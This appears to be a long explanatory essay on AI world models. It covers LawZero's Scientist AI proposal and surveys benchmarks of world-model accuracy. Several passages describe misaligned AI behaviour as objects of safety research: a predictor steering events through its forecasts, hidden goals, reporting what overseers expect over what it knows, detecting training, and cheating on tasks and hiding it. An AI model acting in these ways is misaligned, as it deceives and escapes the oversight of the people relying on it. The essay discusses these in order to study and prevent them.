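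For harder questions, the Explainer generates intermediate statements, the Predictor evaluates them, and the system averages the results. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might generate a sketch of a proof. The design can tolerate misleading or self-serving statements from the Explainer because only the Predictor assigns their probabilities.

Finally, a program called the Scaffold determines whether to release the answer. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a harm defined by the designers, both if the answer is released and if it isn't. In LawZero's example, someone asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the Scaffold withholds it. The Scaffold would presumably release the answer about the flat Earth.

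### What training may not reward

LawZero's central requirement, "consequence invariance", is that no part of training may reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or because of what someone expects or wants them to cause. This rules out reinforcement learning from the effects of the Predictor's answers. Engineers also may not compare two saved versions of the Predictor by how accurate their forecasts proved after release, because a version could do well by making events more predictable. LawZero's example is a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

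Taken strictly, the rule also forbids developers from choosing next year's Predictor based on the results of using this year's, which a company with competitors would find hard to obey.

The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. As in the bank example, it treats a published answer as an action. If $\widetilde{Q}$ is the published answer and $q$ is a possible value, the Scaffold can ask for

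$$Q(y \mid x, \operatorname{do}(\widetilde{Q} = q))$$

which is the probability of $y$ if the system publishes $q$. Training may correct this forecast, but it may not favour a Predictor because publishing $q$ has good effects. If people later record what happened, those records can be used only in a later training run, as ordinary evidence. When several announcements would each come true, or none would, the Scaffold has to choose by explicit rules that people can audit. *The Scientist AI* acknowledges that getting accurate answers to such "what if you said $q$?" questions remains an open problem.

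*The Scientist AI* also gives a simple example of how a preference can enter training. A classifier that learns from ordinary log loss has no preference between outcomes, but one that gives double weight to one outcome does. Suppose the river floods on 20% of festival weekends. If every flood counts twice in training, the model learns a probability of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.2}{2 \times 0.2 + 0.8} = 33\%$$

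If the engineers instead give double weight to every question about floods, whether or not a flood happened, the best answer is still 20%. Bengio and colleagues rely on this second kind of weighting when they require a minimum share of training questions to be about the harm that the guardrail must detect. This is selection by interest, because it affects where a limited Predictor is most accurate but not which answer is correct.

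They also define consequence invariance mathematically, based on swapping futures that the prior treats alike. Suppose a counter moves up or down by one every minute, and its chance of moving up equals the forecast a Predictor publishes, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. A Predictor with the goal of getting the counter to 10 could publish 75% whenever the counter was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. Every forecast would be accurate, so checking accuracy wouldn't reveal that the Predictor was steering the counter.

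Swapping up and down exposes a Predictor that steers the counter to 10. If a consequence-invariant Predictor publishes a 75% chance of moving up when the counter is at 5, it must publish a 25% chance of moving up when the counter is at −5, which pushes the counter away from 10. It therefore can't steer the counter to 10 from every starting point. Bengio and colleagues point out that it could still steer the counter to 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is. They also prove that the Bayesian posterior always passes the test. A partly trained Predictor almost certainly fails it, so they require only that the training process treat swapped futures alike, and they admit that it is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether training does this.

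### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Training starts from a random network, which has no coherent goals, and is meant to end at a posterior that has no stake in its answers. But training could still pass through or stop at a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of this.

A Predictor counts as "dangerous" if releasing its answers raises the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, of a harmful event $H$ by more than a set limit. The designers choose both $H$ and the limit. They use the posterior to compare the probability of $H$ when the system releases every answer that passes the guardrail with its probability when the system releases nothing. A rise from 1% to 2%, for example, is an increase of about 0.7 in log-odds.

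Next, they group Predictors into bands with similar training error. The limit is

$$\Pr(\text{training has produced a dangerous Predictor by step } t) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

where "by step $t$" means that the Predictor is dangerous at that step. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the share in any band. The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the share across all bands can't be higher either. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a million and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 100, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 10,000. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ is also a million, the limit is 100%, which tells us nothing.

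The argument therefore depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot could gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged about 100 important messages to each user. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio makes a similar point about Go, where a player with a 1% chance of finding a good move at random would find 100 in a row with probability $10^{-200}$.

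The theorem doesn't assume that misjudgments are independent, and the paper gives the chatbot figure only as an illustration. Mistakes often have a common cause, though. If one Predictor in 1,000 has learned a meaning of "harm" that leaves out gradual manipulation, that single error could cause all 10,000 misjudgments, and the dangerous share would be about one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would clash with paraphrases, contradictions and other evidence, and so raise the training error. This is plausible for a crude misunderstanding, but less so for a subtle one that affects few training questions. They acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant mistakes hardly change the training error.

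The paper argues that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because consequence invariance removes any direct reason for training to favour dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that helps with prediction. The paper gives reasons to expect this effect to be small but doesn't prove that it is.

Nobody can calculate either number directly. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Random networks rarely predict well, so researchers would need special sampling methods to study the low-error bands that matter most.

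The theorem covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself, not misuse, unintentional mistakes or agents that someone builds with the Predictor. It also measures harm using the posterior's own estimates, and the wider safety case assumes that even a perfect copy of the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. Many releases that are each acceptable could together pose a serious risk. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

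Using the guardrail also means assuming that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. If the river is rising, people may die because a system gave no answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

### Accurate compared with what?

The paper argues separately that the Predictor will be accurate, by which it means close to the posterior, not to the true probabilities. If nobody recorded the shepherd's phone calls, a Predictor could match the posterior exactly and still give bad advice about the gate. Bringing the posterior closer to the truth would take better data or a better prior, since more computing power only helps the Predictor approximate the posterior.

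Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one of the causal models included in the prior is correct. They allow any model that someone could write in natural language, mathematics or computer code, so this assumption is much weaker than it would be for an ordinary statistical model. They also assume that future events follow causal mechanisms that already operated in the past. This second assumption seems safe for physics, but less so for a society in which people are starting to rely on the Predictor.

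The prior is supposed to be neutral, for example by favouring models with short descriptions. As with Solomonoff's prior, though, which descriptions are short depends on the language they are written in. Consequence invariance doesn't remove this dependence, because its definition takes the prior as given. If the mayor's engineers chose a prior that made a festival flood unlikely, a Predictor could report the resulting 5% probability, satisfy consequence invariance and count as honest. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberately engineered priors and data from their argument.

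The paper also assumes that facts will usually explain what people say better than other statements do. This works well for the shape of the Earth, since one fact explains travellers' reports, satellite pictures and textbooks in many languages. The assumption is less reliable when everyone repeats the same source. Suppose every family by the river says that it never floods in May, and nobody has kept records. The saying might come from centuries of observation or from one ancestor's confident claim. A good posterior would remain uncertain, but a Predictor that had learned to expect facts behind popular claims might be too confident that the saying is true. The paper says researchers still have to test the assumption.

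Contextualization may be the proposal's weakest point. Bengio and colleagues specify what it has to do but give no algorithm for it. Their examples also leave the boundary between verified facts and claims unclear. The paper lists "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Yet the paper also counts communicated scientific theories as claims, so that the Predictor can doubt the current consensus, and Bengio would count even statements in scientific papers as claims.

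The choice matters because the posterior gives every factual observation a probability of 100%. If the mayor's office got "The new gate has ended flooding" recorded as an observation, no later flood would lower that statement's probability, though the Predictor might explain the flood in some strange way that fits the record. Recording almost everything as a claim avoids this, but leaves the Predictor with few examples of established facts outside mathematics and measurement. Bengio and colleagues favour this cautious option and rely on the hidden variables to make up for the shortage of examples.

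An audience member at Bengio's talk asked whether attackers could exploit the same step by planting false data. Bengio replied that a planted web page would enter the data only as something somebody wrote. The paper adds that this doesn't protect against an attack on the contextualization program itself.

The remaining guarantee concerns overconfidence. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, the Predictor is overconfident if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%, or below 5% when the posterior gives it more than 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such overconfidence becomes rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask, and that assumption is most of what a sceptic would want them to prove. Even if it holds, the Predictor could give confident wrong answers to rare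 questions.

### What a model has worked out and what it reports

A system can have an accurate world model and still give inaccurate answers. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues named the problem of getting such a system to report what it has inferred "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Suppose a model learns from the gatekeepers' reports and infers from other evidence when a gauge is broken. When asked whether the river is high, it could give its best estimate or the answer the gatekeepers would report. If the gatekeepers never notice a broken gauge, both ways of answering fit their reports equally well.

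Scientist AI is designed to reduce this problem by naming its hidden variables in ordinary language. "The river is high" is one variable and "The keeper reported that the river is high" is another, so users can ask about either. The Explainer must also list the variables it relies on, and the Predictor's probabilities for them affect the answer. A made-up rationale should therefore tend to produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalizes.

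Bengio imagines a Predictor that sorts statements into true, false and unknown. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, we could trust its confident "true" and "false" answers, but it might answer "unknown" even when it had worked out the answer. He doesn't claim that this solves ELK, but it may be enough for safety, because a guardrail can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act.

Most questions about harm concern uncertain events, which this argument doesn't cover directly. Bengio proposes asking about their probability instead. Whether a flood will happen tomorrow is uncertain, but "the posterior probability of a flood tomorrow is between 15% and 25%" is already either true or false, given the data and the prior. Working out which may take more computing power than anyone has, so the Predictor may still have to answer "unknown".

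All this depends on the variables keeping their ordinary meanings. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that these meanings drift. For example, the variable called "The river is high" could come to represent "Most people would call the river high". Measuring the river would reveal the difference, but nobody can directly measure another person's intentions, which people will often want to ask about. The paper argues that using the same words across many contexts should keep their meanings stable. It suggests tests with paraphrases, translations and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone said. It also acknowledges that a network might represent things that no sentence captures.

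### Moral claims and the choice of harm

If someone writes that torture is wrong, contextualization records that this person said so. People who think moral claims can be true and people who think such claims only express attitudes can both accept that record. Bengio and colleagues say the Predictor is not guaranteed to reach the moral truth, if there is one. Their accuracy argument covers only statements that are definitely true or false.

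That works for "Torture is wrong", but many sentences describe and judge at once. Suppose a newspaper reports that the council treated the labourers cruelly. If the contextualization program treats this as a claim about the world, the Explainer has to add that claim as a hidden variable and the Predictor has to give it a probability. If the program treats it as an expression of attitude, the Predictor can forecast only who would say it. Either choice assumes a position in the dispute over thick concepts, and the paper doesn't explain how the program should decide.

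The guardrail faces the same difficulty, since "harm" also both describes and judges. Bengio and colleagues say that people must define the harmful event, and acknowledge that they haven't solved how to define it well. Bengio hopes societies will make the choice democratically. The Predictor can help by considering several meanings. Suppose opening the gate has a 1% chance of causing harm if a farmer who accepted compensation doesn't count as harmed, and a 40% chance if the farmer does. If the Predictor gives the first meaning a probability of 70% and the second 30%, the overall probability of harm is 12.7%, which a cautious guardrail would take seriously. But the 70% and 30% can only be estimates of what the people who wrote the rule meant, not of which meaning they ought to have chosen.

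LawZero accepts this limit and describes the result as neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but not a saint either. The Predictor can forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it does not prefer actions that respect the principle.

*The Scientist AI* says that human science should not aim for this kind of neutrality. It agrees with Haraway and Longino that human questions and interests rightly shape science, and calls this partiality "not a defect but a condition of responsibility". It proposes a disinterested machine because nobody yet knows whether an AI can handle that responsibility.

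People would therefore keep the responsibility and still have many choices to make. The Predictor doesn't look for new evidence. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions and doesn't try to find out which is right. Someone else has to decide which experiments to run and where to put the gauges, so the poor quarter could still get a vague forecast even though the Predictor has no stake in the outcome.

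### Objections and evidence

A common objection is that a good enough predictor would develop goals anyway. An online essay, *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, argues that the model that best fits the data is likely to pursue goals, because goal-directed reasoning works on so many problems. A critic replied that engineers fit a model to past observations and extrapolate, rather than trapping an existing agent in a box and asking it for predictions. That answers the simplest version of the objection, but a model fitted to past data could still contain goal-directed reasoning if that helped it fit the data. Bengio and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that a hidden planner would have to make many coordinated errors to do serious harm. How well this answers the objection depends on the size of the two numbers in their bound. They also give the Predictor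 no memory from one question to the next, which makes long plans harder to carry out.

Another audience member asked Bengio whether an AI that can predict agents already has an agent's abilities. Bengio agreed that people could turn the Predictor into an agent by asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, and then doing it. The difference, in his view, is that they would know they were doing so. *The Scientist AI* suggests that a public version should refuse questions about how agents would behave. This would prevent some misuse, but also many useful forecasts that depend on how people behave.

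A system that never acts may also be unable to learn what causes what. This problem can be serious, as with the log of gate positions, in which an open gate looks dangerous. But the Predictor can learn from experiments that other people have run, and Bengio and colleagues allow separate programs to search databases or run simulations for it. The problem remains wherever nobody has done the right experiment, as it would for a human scientist working only from published data.

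Practical objections may matter more. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that the approach requires changing only the training objective and how engineers process the data. He suggested that the result might be more capable than current systems. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, doubted this, because AI companies would then have a good reason to invest in the approach. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to what they already do. According to Wiblin's summary, critics also question whether the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory, and whether it will arrive in time. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while training a system to match the leading models would cost billions.

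There is also market demand for agents, and Bengio now plans to build one from the Predictor. It would choose actions by estimating how likely each is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The July 2026 paper's guarantee doesn't cover such an agent, which LawZero is still researching.

Experiments could settle some of these disputes, but LawZero had published none on the Predictor by late November 2026. The one experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page tested whether ordinary language models can detect interference with their internal activity. The researchers masked part of the activity at one sentence or added random noise to it, and models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence. Engineers sometimes use similar masking in training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. The result doesn't show whether contextualization or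 consequence invariance works.

Bengio and colleagues want to train the Predictor from scratch, but suggest a cheaper first test. Researchers could further train an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective, and see whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely. In November 2026, Bengio told CBS News (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*) that LawZero had shifted towards goals it could reach sooner, because AI was advancing faster than he had expected. LawZero now wants to demonstrate a training method that doesn't lead AI systems to cheat on their tasks and hide it.

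## Measuring accuracy where the true rules are known

LawZero hasn't yet measured how accurate its Predictor is, but researchers have tested many other world models. The cleanest tests use games, street maps and simulations, where the true rules are known. In chess, the rules determine which moves are legal in every position, so a tester can compare the model's answer with the correct one. Someone testing a river model has only the record of what the river did, and one dry day can't show whether a 20% forecast was right. Chu and colleagues similarly distinguish physical tasks, where testers can often check a prediction against equations or a simulator, from scientific ones, where they usually need new observations because nobody fully knows the mechanism.

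The rules for how a bishop moves don't depend on what anyone wants. But what people wanted when they played the games or made the journeys in the training data can affect what a model learns about the rules.

### Two routes to the same corner

In the disk-dropping game described earlier, a model that knows nothing about the board can still pick a legal move almost every time. Vafa and colleagues proposed stricter tests in the same 2024 paper, based on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. The theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For any two states that really differ in such a world, some sequence of moves, possibly a long one, is legal from one and illegal from the other.

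Suppose two street corners each have exits to the north and east only. After going north, a driver from the first corner can turn west, but a driver from the second would hit a wall. A model that confuses the corners gives the right exits at both, and its mistake appears only one turn later. If many corners in a city look alike in this way, a model can confuse a lot of them and still make few illegal turns.

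The compression test takes two routes that end at the same corner, with the same destination still ahead, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes that end in different situations. Let $D$ be the set of all continuations that are legal after the first route but not after the second, and let $B$ be the continuations in $D$ that separate the two only at their last turn. Write $\hat{D}$ and $\hat{B}$ for the same sets according to the model. Then

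$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat{D}|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{B} \cap D|}{|\hat{B}|}$$

Recall is the share of the real differences that the model finds, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. They took a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections, turned journeys across it into directions such as "north, east, north", and trained the networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street, and a third from random walks.

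| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Almost 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | Almost 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | Almost 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The first network found the shortest route on 97% of journeys it hadn't seen in training, but it treated two routes to the same place alike in only a tenth of cases.

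Some of that low score may come from the researchers' definition of "allows", which required a network to give a turn a probability above 1%. A network trained on shortest routes can be expected to give less than that to a street leading away from the destination, even if it has learned that the street exists. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers interrupted journeys by replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. When they did this to 10% of turns, the shortest-route network completed a valid journey 6% of the time, down from 99%. The random-walk network still completed every journey.

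But even the random-walk network had no coherent map. When Vafa and colleagues drew the city implied by its directions, using real streets wherever possible, they got streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. When they instead added random mistakes to correct directions, at the network's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. The network's errors were therefore not just occasional deviations from an accurate map.

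### Legal moves and good moves

A shortest route reflects what drivers want as well as where the streets are. A turn may be missing from the data because the street doesn't exist or because no sensible driver has a reason to take it. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games did about as well on ordinary tests as one trained on artificially generated games, but it failed the compression and distinction tests and broke down as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves on it.

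*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) looks for the same weakness in chess. In the paper, a model is sound if, after any legal sequence of moves, it plays a legal move whenever one exists, and complete if it can also generate every legal game.

No general method can learn a game's exact rules from examples of legal play alone, a result that Balogh and Jelasity trace to a 1967 paper by E. Mark Gold. Suppose the rules might allow any number of passes, or at most one, or at most two, and so on. A learner has seen many legal games, none with more than five passes. It must eventually conclude that the limit is five, or it will fail when five is the limit. But once it does, the next game could contain six passes, and the same thing could happen at six, seven and eight. If the rules allow any number of passes, the games could continue like this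 forever, and the learner would never settle on the right answer.

Soundness alone is easier to achieve, because a learner that never passes more often than it has seen someone pass will obey every version of the rules, though it will leave out some legal games. A learner could also avoid the problem if a teacher showed it labelled examples of illegal games, or if its prior excluded most of the possible rules.

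Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers on six collections of games and then had each one play black against an adversary. The adversary's own moves are always legal. After a sequence of moves $s$, the strongest adversary looks at the probabilities $M$ that the network gives to its possible replies, and plays the move $a$ after which some illegal reply $b$ looks most attractive:

$$a^* = \underset{a \text{ legal}}{\arg\max} \; \max_{b \text{ illegal}} \; M(b \mid s, a)$$

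The network loses if it makes an illegal move or wrongly treats the game as over. Half the networks learned in the usual way, from the move the player made. The others learned from the full set of legal moves in each position. The table gives the share of games a network lost when it chose among its four most likely options at each step.

| Training games | Usual training, random opponent | Usual training, strongest adversary | Legal-move training, random opponent | Legal-move training, strongest adversary |
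|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96% | 99.8% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 million random | 70% | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 95% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 8 million by a chess engine | 33% | 79% | 93% | 98% |
| 16 million by people online | 25% | 65% | 91% | 98% |

None of the networks was sound, although those trained on the three largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary test games. More data helped with both kinds of training.

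The table makes legal-move training look worse than it was. Those networks often lasted much longer before they failed, and many broke down only after about 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Many failures were also wrong endings rather than illegal moves. When the network trained in the usual way on 10 million random games always played its first choice, the strongest adversary made it fail 97% of the time, but made it play an illegal move only 45% of the time.

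The good results in the bottom row are misleading too. When that network always played its first choice, the strongest adversary beat it in just under 40% of games that began with an opening from its training data, and in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity think the network seemed sound because it had learned to play well, which kept the games in familiar positions. They point out that a network trained on expert games can't tell an illegal move from a bad one, since experts make neither.

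A world model trained on records of sensible behaviour can therefore encode people's preferences as if they were rules. If the gatekeepers have never opened the relief gate at low water, we can't tell from the log whether the gate jams at low water or the keepers saw no point in opening it. Training on every legal move would remove the ambiguity, but it requires someone who already knows the rules.

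### The planets and the wrong law of gravity

The tests described so far examine what a model does in the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a trained network generalizes when it learns something new, using a method they call an inductive-bias probe. They reasoned from the no-free-lunch theorems that a network that has learned the rules of a world should favour patterns consistent with those rules.

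To probe a network trained on Othello, the researchers give each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 examples. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same label to different orders of play that lead to the same position, and should not consistently give matching labels to different positions. Networks that nearly always made legal moves did poorly on this test. They were more likely to confuse two positions with the same legal next moves, which were all they had needed to know in training. Similarly, the maze model that confused two equally valuable rooms had not needed to tell them apart in training.

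The best-known experiment concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. Finally, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's answers. They got a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. When they gave a simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times, so the search wasn't at fault. They concluded that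 the network had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb.

Other researchers have questioned whether this means the network had no world model. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. A circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds in its internal representation, and a network that can't measure distance accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

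Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on exact coordinates, with some noise added so that the networks learned to recover from their own errors. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100, their activations contained an almost exact description of the planet's elliptical orbit, as in Kepler's laws. With only two, which are enough to work out a planet's position and velocity, they contained an almost exact value for the force, as in Newton's. In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu concludes that "world models are not unique" and notes that people can predict where a ball will land without knowing Newtonian mechanics.

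This is a good objection to treating Newton's law as the only correct answer. For one planet circling one sun, the two descriptions predict the same orbit, and the networks that fitted ellipses made the more accurate long-range forecasts. But Newton's law also covers what would happen if a second star passed nearby, which a model that can only continue ellipses can't predict. A tester who wants to know whether a model is correct still has to say which questions it should be able to answer. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler world, with one planet and a sun of fixed strength, so their results don't establish that the original network had learned Kepler's laws.

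Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the extra training may have destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. When they repeated the planet experiment, further training made the network discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. That fits the original experiment, where three of the five strange laws contain only a mass. When Internò and colleagues examined the unchanged network's activations, they recovered the inverse-square relationship with distance.

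They also found that further training can make a model look better than it is. One of their networks predicted a simulated supernova badly, and its activations held little usable information about the energy of the gas. After full retraining to estimate that energy, it gave fairly accurate answers. So results after retraining, whether good or bad, don't reliably show what a network knew before. Those results still matter to anyone who plans to retrain a model for a new task, because they need the model to keep its knowledge during retraining.

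### Finding information inside a network

The alternative to retraining is a probe in the more usual sense, a small separate model that reads a network's internal activity. The simplest kind is linear:

$$\hat{s} = Wh + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations and $\hat{s}$ is an estimate of something about the world, such as the force on a planet. The researchers fit $W$ and $b$ to examples without changing the network. If the estimates are also good in new conditions, the activations contain the information in a simple form. Behaviour alone can't show this, because a network that fails a task may lack the information or may have it and not use it.

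The moves played so far determine the position on a chessboard, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position from any record of the moves, even if the network had never done so. Researchers keep probes simple for this reason, and a comparison with an untrained network also helps to rule this out. In the Manhattan experiment, a linear probe found the current intersection 10% of the time in an untrained network and at least 91% of the time in the trained ones.

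But the shortest-route network, which had a probe score of 91%, treated two routes to the same place alike only 10% of the time. Its activations contained the location, but the directions it gave often didn't depend on the location correctly.

Balogh and Jelasity found stronger evidence of this gap in chess. They trained some networks to report the board position as well as the next move. With enough training games, the reported position was almost always right, yet these networks were hardly any sounder than the others. In another test, an adversary chose moves to make the probe misread the board. If the networks had been choosing moves based on the board the probe read, their illegal moves should have been legal on that board. For networks trained on the largest collections of games, this was seldom so. In the most extreme case, only 2% of the illegal moves were legal on the probe's board,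 so information in the network's activations would have ruled out nearly all of them.

These probes read only the last layer of one kind of network, so an earlier layer might contain a version of the board that does influence play. Other researchers have argued that Othello networks do use the boards that probes find. Settling such disputes requires changing the information inside the network and checking whether its output changes to match, as Cho and colleagues did with moral value and grammar. According to IAIFI, an American AI and physics research institute, one group has set out four criteria for showing that a network uses a particular method. The group concluded that transformers trained on a simple oscillator compute its motion with the matrix exponential, a formula that physicists also use.

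The evidence that Liu and colleagues' networks represent Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force comes from linear probes, so it has the same weakness. The networks that represented the ellipses almost exactly also contained a fair approximation of the force, and the others represented the force almost exactly and the ellipses fairly well. The probes show which quantity each network represented better, but not which one it used. Letcher and colleagues' method avoids probes, but requires an agent that has learned Q-values.

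### World models written as code

People can inspect a world model without a probe if it is a program they can read. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn written descriptions into formal games. Each game had to list the players, the possible states, the actions open to each player, the probability of each result and what each player would observe. A planner could then use the game to choose actions.

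Such a world model can fail at three levels. It may not run, or may contain mistakes such as probabilities that don't add up to 1. It may run but have the wrong states and transitions. Or it may have a plausible structure and still misrepresent the situation, for example by leaving out someone the decision affects.

Djaffal and colleagues wrote reference versions of nine simple games by hand. They matched states, actions and players that the language model had named differently, then compared everything that could happen in the first three steps. "Coverage" is the share of the reference that the language model reproduced, and "precision" is the share of the language model's version that the reference supports.

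| Language model | Passed the mechanical check | Average coverage | Average precision | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 27 | 31% | 14% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 of 27 | 33% | 27% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 of 27 | 56% | 49% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 of 27 | 53% | 45% | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 of 27 | 43% | 41% | 6 |

Of 135 world models, 134 passed the mechanical check but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The average F1 score, which combines coverage and precision, was 0.37 out of 1. Most errors were additions. In a game with two possible bids, Claude Opus 5 included four, although the instructions ruled out invented bids, and produced a world with 101 states. In a separate set of open-ended situations, most of the language models left things out instead.

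A low score doesn't always mean an error. The comparison also penalizes a model for splitting one state into two, even when the split is harmless, and the language models had their reasoning switched off for these games. Scores varied more between games than between language models, which Djaffal and colleagues take as a sign that some descriptions have several reasonable formal versions. An invented bid is a mistake under any of these versions. But when a description leaves open how finely to divide the states, the reference reflects one choice among several, and the score measures agreement with that choice.

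The third level is the hardest to check. Djaffal and colleagues used automatic checklists of what each world model should include or avoid, and haven't yet had people review the results. All 135 world models for the nine games passed, including those with the wrong structure.

In one experiment directly relevant to normative bias, the researchers wrote 14 scenarios about local customs and gave each to five language models twice, once with the country named and once without. In one scenario, a robot is arranging seats for a company dinner in Riyadh. The host wants men and women at the same tables, but a staff member says privately that the venue prefers to separate them. Naming the country hardly changed the checklist scores, but it reduced agreement with the reference structure for four of the five language models. None of the language models used a stereotyped word. The differences were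 in which outcomes could happen and how many steps led to them, so they would have affected a planner without any sign that the country's name was the cause.

Djaffal and colleagues don't call this bias yet. A country's name is evidence about what a venue's staff are likely to do, and a model that ignored it might predict less accurately. They also collected only one answer for each version of each scenario, although identical requests for the nine games had often produced different structures. They would need many answers to each version, and some record of how such dinners turn out, to separate prejudice from evidence and chance.

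## Measuring accuracy in the physical and social world

Outside games and simulations, testers have only partial substitutes for an answer key. The most direct is a record of what happened, but it covers only the actions people took and the places where someone was measuring. Physical laws also cover actions nobody has tried. If a model predicts that more water will leave a sealed pipe than entered it, the model is wrong regardless of what was recorded. But physical laws alone can't settle most forecasts, because they allow more than one outcome, such as a town flooding or staying dry.

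A trusted simulator gives an answer for any action, but that answer is only as good as the simulator. The council could also judge its model by whether floods do less damage once the gatekeepers rely on it, but a few dry years might produce the same improvement. For elections, wars and prices, forecasters publish probabilities in advance and later compare them with the outcomes. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

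### From realistic pictures to better decisions

In their survey of June 2026, Yu and colleagues arranged the tests for models that guide robots and other machines on a ladder of eight levels:

| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does the output look real? | Image quality scores, people's preferences |
| L1 | Does the prediction match a recorded future? | Differences between predicted and real video frames |
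| L2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | Verdicts from people or from another AI model |
| L3 | Does it look physically possible? | Checks that objects don't vanish or pass through one another |
| L4 | Does a different action lead to the right difference in outcome? | Several actions tried from the same starting point |
| L5 | Does the model predict success and failure correctly? | Predicted and actual success rates |
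| L6 | Does it rank policies in the right order? | Comparison with their ranking in reality |
| L7 | Do people or machines make better decisions with it? | Results after planning or training with the model |

The levels don't form a single scale. A model that predicts an abstract summary of the future produces no pictures to judge at L0, but may still be good for planning at L7. A model can also do well at L0 and poorly at L7. Yu and colleagues cite WorldArena, a benchmark that scored models on sixteen measures of video quality and on their usefulness for robots. The two rankings didn't match.

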